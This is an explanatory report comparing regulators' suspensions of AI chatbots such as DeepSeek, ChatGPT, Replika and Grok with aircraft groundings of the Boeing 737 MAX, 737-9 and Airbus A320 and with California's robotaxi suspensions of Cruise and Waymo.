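DeepSeek's website was still accessible from Italy more than ten months after the ban. On 10 December 2025, officials from Italy's competition and consumer authority, AGCM, typed "Hi, how are you?" into the chatbot in Italian, and it answered. AGCM reported the test in a decision of 16 December (AGCM, 2025) in a separate case about DeepSeek's warnings that its answers may be false.

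The AGCM closed its case after DeepSeek promised to warn users in Italian that answers may be inaccurate, and to translate its terms of use and show them to anyone connecting from an Italian internet address. The AGCM noted that this would be the first version of the site adapted to a single country. It had therefore secured improvements to a service that another Italian authority, the Garante, had ordered to stop handling Italians' data. DeepSeek could have obeyed that order, because if it can recognise Italian addresses to show them the translated terms, it can also block them, as OpenAI did.

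Italy's ban on DeepSeek still appears to be in force. Global Trade Alert's *Italy* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists it as active with no revocation date. The entry is weak evidence because it describes the measure as a removal from app stores, which DeepSeek carried out itself before the order. But the Garante has not announced lifting the ban, and no fine or final decision is known.

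DeepSeek's models would have remained available in Italy even if the two companies had fully obeyed the order. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers without sending DeepSeek any user data. The order covers only what the two companies do with personal data as part of their own service, and it does not mention the weights. An Italian business that offers a chatbot based on these models is responsible for the data it processes, and the Garante would have to issue a separate order to stop it. The EDPB said in December 2024 that an authority may, in some cases, order a developer to delete a model trained unlawfully on personal data, but this would not remove copies that other people had already downloaded.

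### Other ways of interrupting a service

South Korea's milder request to DeepSeek led to changes that the Garante's stricter order had not. In February 2025 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces the country's data protection law, recommended that DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app while it fixed its privacy problems. DeepSeek agreed, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and appointed a local representative. It withdrew the app from the Korean stores on 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it and the website stayed open, so the pause did very little to protect existing users. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, to companies in China and the United States without their consent. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, revised its privacy policy and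 restored downloads on 28 April.

The Garante's power again proved limited when, on 1 October 2025, it issued an urgent temporary limitation order against the company behind ClothOff, based in the British Virgin Islands. ClothOff uses AI to turn photographs of clothed people into fake nude images. The Garante objected that anyone, including a child, could use it on a picture of anyone else, and that the service did not check whether the person shown had agreed. The legal basis was again Article 58(2)(f). The main victims are the people in the photographs, who may never have used the service. Blocking users in Italy protects them only in part, because someone abroad can still upload a picture of a person in Italy. It is unclear whether the company closed its site to Italy, and the Garante is not known to have lifted the order.

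In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, through internet providers. This step, which the Garante could not take, meant they did not have to rely on xAI to cut off access. Both countries acted because users had used Grok to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent, not because of how xAI handled users' data. Indonesia's communications ministry acted on 10 January under a 2020 regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems. Malaysia's communications regulator followed a day later under the country's communications law, after judging the company's replies to its warnings inadequate.

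Even these blocks did not fully cut off access to Grok. The social network X, into which Grok is built, stayed online, and Grok's account there kept answering users. People could also reach the chatbot's own website by using a VPN or changing their settings. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X had added safeguards against such images. Indonesia did so on 1 February, after X described its measures in a letter, but warned that it would block Grok again if the company broke its promises.

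## How do these suspensions compare with aircraft groundings?

Before an aircraft can carry passengers, an aviation authority has to issue a type certificate for its design and an airworthiness certificate for the individual aircraft, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly. Companies don't need a comparable approval to launch a chatbot in Italy, so the Garante had no certificate to suspend and could only restrict what they did with personal data.

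### How an authority grounds an aircraft

The usual tool is the airworthiness directive. An authority issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. The directive identifies the aircraft, the work they need and the deadline. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2025-0268-E* (2025) cites EU rules under which nobody may operate an aircraft covered by a directive except as the directive allows. Many directives give airlines time to do the work during ordinary maintenance. An emergency directive can require it before the next flight, which grounds the aircraft until the work is done, although the aircraft keeps its certificates.

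When a safety emergency requires immediate action, US law also lets the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issue an emergency order that takes effect at once. The FAA must then immediately start a proceeding on the emergency. It used such an order to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, before anyone had established what was wrong with the aircraft.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after that. The FAA kept saying the aircraft was safe while dozens of countries grounded it, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

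The FAA changed course on 13 March. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited new evidence from the wreckage and from satellite tracking of the flight. The evidence pointed to similarities between the crashes and a possible shared cause, which the FAA wanted to investigate further. The order barred US airlines from flying the MAX anywhere and all other airlines from flying it in the United States. Aircraft already in the air could land but not take off again. The FAA could still allow flights without passengers for storage, repairs or testing. An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate, and its pilots could be fined or lose their own certificates.

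The order did not list conditions for the aircraft's return. The FAA worked them out during the investigation, which identified seven safety issues. The best known was flight-control software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing redesigned the system to use two flight-control computers at the same time.

According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency tested how the new software handled failures, audited how Boeing had developed it and flew the modified aircraft with Boeing. Crews from four airlines took part in workload tests. Authorities from Brazil, Canada and the EU joined the FAA in evaluating the new pilot training. The FAA also consulted the public on the design changes and the training, and its administrator, Steve Dickson, flew the aircraft for two hours.

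Dickson rescinded the order on 18 November 2020, 616 days after the FAA issued it. According to the FAA's notice of the rescission (2020), airlines still had to modify each existing US aircraft and retrain their pilots before returning it to service. FlightGlobal (2020) reported that other authorities had yet to approve the changes for their own regions.

### The Boeing 737-9

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX in flight. Alaska grounded its 65 aircraft of this model that night, according to Flightradar24's *The 737-9 MAX grounding*. The next day it put 18 of them back into service because it had recently inspected their door plugs, but it withdrew them again when the FAA issued an emergency directive later that day.

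The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* (2024) prohibited further flight until airlines had inspected each aircraft and made any repairs using a method the FAA approved. It applied only to 737-9s with a door plug. The FAA counted 171 such aircraft flown by US airlines or in US territory.

The FAA first estimated that each inspection would take four to eight hours, but agreeing on how to do the inspections took much longer. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) records that the agency approved a method on 8 January, but Boeing was revising its instructions the next day after feedback. On 12 January the FAA demanded data from 40 trial inspections before it would approve the new instructions. It approved them on 24 January 2024, 18 days after the directive. Alaska planned to resume flying a few of the aircraft on 26 January and United on 28 January, according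 to Australian Aviation's *FAA lifts MAX 9 ban but puts Boeing on notice* (2024).

The FAA grounded 171 aircraft because one had lost its door plug. United's mechanics then found bolts that needed tightening on other aircraft, and Alaska's found loose hardware. These findings supported the FAA's decision to ground the whole group.

### The Airbus A320 and its software

On 30 October 2025, the nose of a JetBlue A320 dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost a little height, the autopilot stayed on and the rest of the flight was uneventful. Airbus suspected the computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that tilt and roll the aircraft. EASA (2026) later said the computer's weakness came from a software update.

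EASA issued an emergency directive on 28 November, 29 days after the incident. It warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded movement could put more strain on the aircraft than its structure could bear. Airlines had until the end of the following day to fix the affected computers. After that, they could fly an unrepaired aircraft only to a repair site and without passengers.

Many of the aircraft were fixed largely by reversing the recent update, which took a few hours at most, although some older ones needed new hardware, ch-aviation (2025) reported. It also noted that EASA had not grounded the A320 as a type, since aircraft without the problem could keep flying. On 1 December, Airbus (2025) announced that fewer than 100 of around 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the fix.

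The FAA issued its own directive on the same day as EASA. Under an agreement between the two sides, it adopted EASA's requirements with only minor changes (*Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes*, 2026). About 550 aircraft on the US register needed the work, which the FAA estimated would take three hours per aircraft.

### California's robotaxi suspensions

California requires companies to get permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before running driverless cars. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had one permit for testing them and another for deploying them to the public. On 2 October 2023, another vehicle in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour.

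Cruise met officials the next day. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the video officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not tell them the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise disputed this account, saying it had shared the material promptly.

On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended both permits. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the grounds, which included findings that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no fixed end, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies. It could request a hearing, but this would not pause the suspension, and police could impound any car it operated under a suspended permit. Cruise could still test cars with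 a safety driver, but it soon stopped its driverless cars across the country. It never regained the driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

The DMV imposed a narrower ban on Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, in November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). From 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety", but they kept running on other streets. The order covers only California, but Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every market, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways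 After A Series Of Incidents*.

Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May because its cars were driving into construction zones. It filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. The problem came back, which led to the November ban. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

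### The cases side by side

| Case | Legal basis | Trigger | Days from trigger to order | Scope | Who carries it out | Condition for return | Days from order to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | Press tests of replies to children | Unknown | Data of users in Italy | Luka | Privacy notice, age gate, data rights | At least 162 |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | Bug exposing conversation titles | 10 | Data of people in Italy | OpenAI | Notices, data rights, new legal basis, age gate | 29 |
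| DeepSeek, 2025 | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | Garante's inquiry of 28 January | 2 | Data of people in Italy | The two companies behind DeepSeek | None stated | Ban not known to have ended; website stayed open |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | US emergency order | Second fatal crash | 3 | US airlines everywhere; all airlines in the US | Airlines and pilots | New software, other modifications, pilot training | 616 |
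| Boeing 737-9, 2024 | US emergency directive | Loss of a door plug | 1 | 171 aircraft | Airlines | Inspection and any repairs | 18 |
| Cruise, 2023 | California permit rules | Car moved with a pedestrian underneath | 22 | Driverless cars in California | Cruise | Proof that it had corrected the deficiencies | Never returned |

The Replika count runs to 14 July 2023, when the service was still closed in Italy. The 737 MAX count ends when the FAA rescinded its order, and the 737-9 count ends when the FAA approved the inspections. In both aircraft cases, passengers waited longer than the count shows.

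The Garante acted about as quickly as the aviation authorities, but the intervals depend on which event starts the count. The FAA acted 135 days after the first 737 MAX crash, and the Garante acted 120 days after ChatGPT's launch.

Aviation regulators also normally act before an inquiry ends. The FAA grounded the MAX because the crashes might have shared a cause, and it called its 737-9 directive an "interim action". The stronger criticism of the ChatGPT order is therefore that the Garante did not explain why it was urgent. When EASA and the FAA skipped the usual consultation on the A320, both cited a specific danger as the reason.

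The orders differ more in whom they bind. The FAA stopped every US airline from flying the MAX, whereas the Garante stopped ChatGPT but not Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which also used OpenAI's technology. It is also hard to fly a grounded aircraft unnoticed, and both the airline and the pilot can lose the right to fly for trying. The Garante had to rely on the companies behind DeepSeek to close their website, but they left it open.

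Aviation authorities also coordinate better across borders. EASA's directive on the A320 applied throughout the EU, and the FAA matched it within a day. The Garante's orders applied only in Italy, and no other EU authority is known to have banned ChatGPT in 2023. But aviation coordination can fail too, as it did when the FAA held out against grounding the MAX.

How long a product took to return mostly reflects how much the company had to change. OpenAI mainly had to add notices, web forms and an age check, whereas Boeing had to redesign a flight-control system. Regulators also checked the changes at different stages. The FAA tested Boeing's changes before it let the MAX fly again, while the Garante published its findings on Replika's age gate only in 2025.

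### Does licensing explain the difference?

One explanation is that aircraft need a licence and chatbots do not, and that AI has little to do with the difference. The Cruise case supports this view. Its cars ran on AI, and the DMV suspended its permits because of how they behaved. The permit system also left it to Cruise to satisfy the DMV before its driverless cars could return. The DMV accused Cruise of withholding information, much as the Garante accused DeepSeek's companies of failing to cooperate, but DeepSeek had no permit that the Garante could suspend.

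But a robotaxi also differs from a chatbot in that it can run someone over. So the Cruise case shows that a regulator can ground an AI system, but not that a licence alone would have made the Italian cases resemble groundings. If Italy had licensed chatbots in 2023, the Garante would have had more leverage over DeepSeek, but it would still have needed a standard for deciding when a chatbot's answers made it unsafe.

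California's freeway ban on Waymo shows that AI systems can also be harder to fix than aircraft, a problem that licensing does not solve. A mechanic can check whether a door plug matches the approved design, and an airline can return an A320's computer to an earlier version of its software. Waymo's cars have to handle roadworks that differ from one site to the next, so a fix can appear to work in July and fail in November. A chatbot faces an even wider range of situations. Going back to an earlier version of ChatGPT would not have helped in 2023 either, because the Garante objected to the use of personal data in training, and earlier versions had also been trained on personal data.

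### Were the Italian orders groundings?

For users in Italy, the suspensions of Replika and ChatGPT were much like aircraft groundings. Each service closed and could return only after its company had met the regulator's conditions. The Garante's president can also act alone in urgent cases, as the head of the FAA can.

Still, the word "grounding" is misleading, because a grounding follows a judgment that an aircraft may be dangerous and applies to every airline the authority can bind. The Garante ruled on how one company handled personal data, so its orders were closer to suspending a single airline over its passenger records. Even that comparison doesn't fit DeepSeek, because its website never closed.

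The word "grounding" suits California's action against Waymo better, and a local news outlet used it in the headline *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV had found a danger on the road and wants evidence that the cars can avoid it. The FAA tested the repair of the fault that caused the MAX crashes before it cleared the plane, whereas the Garante had not tested whether ChatGPT's answers were any more accurate or better suited to children when the service reopened in Italy.
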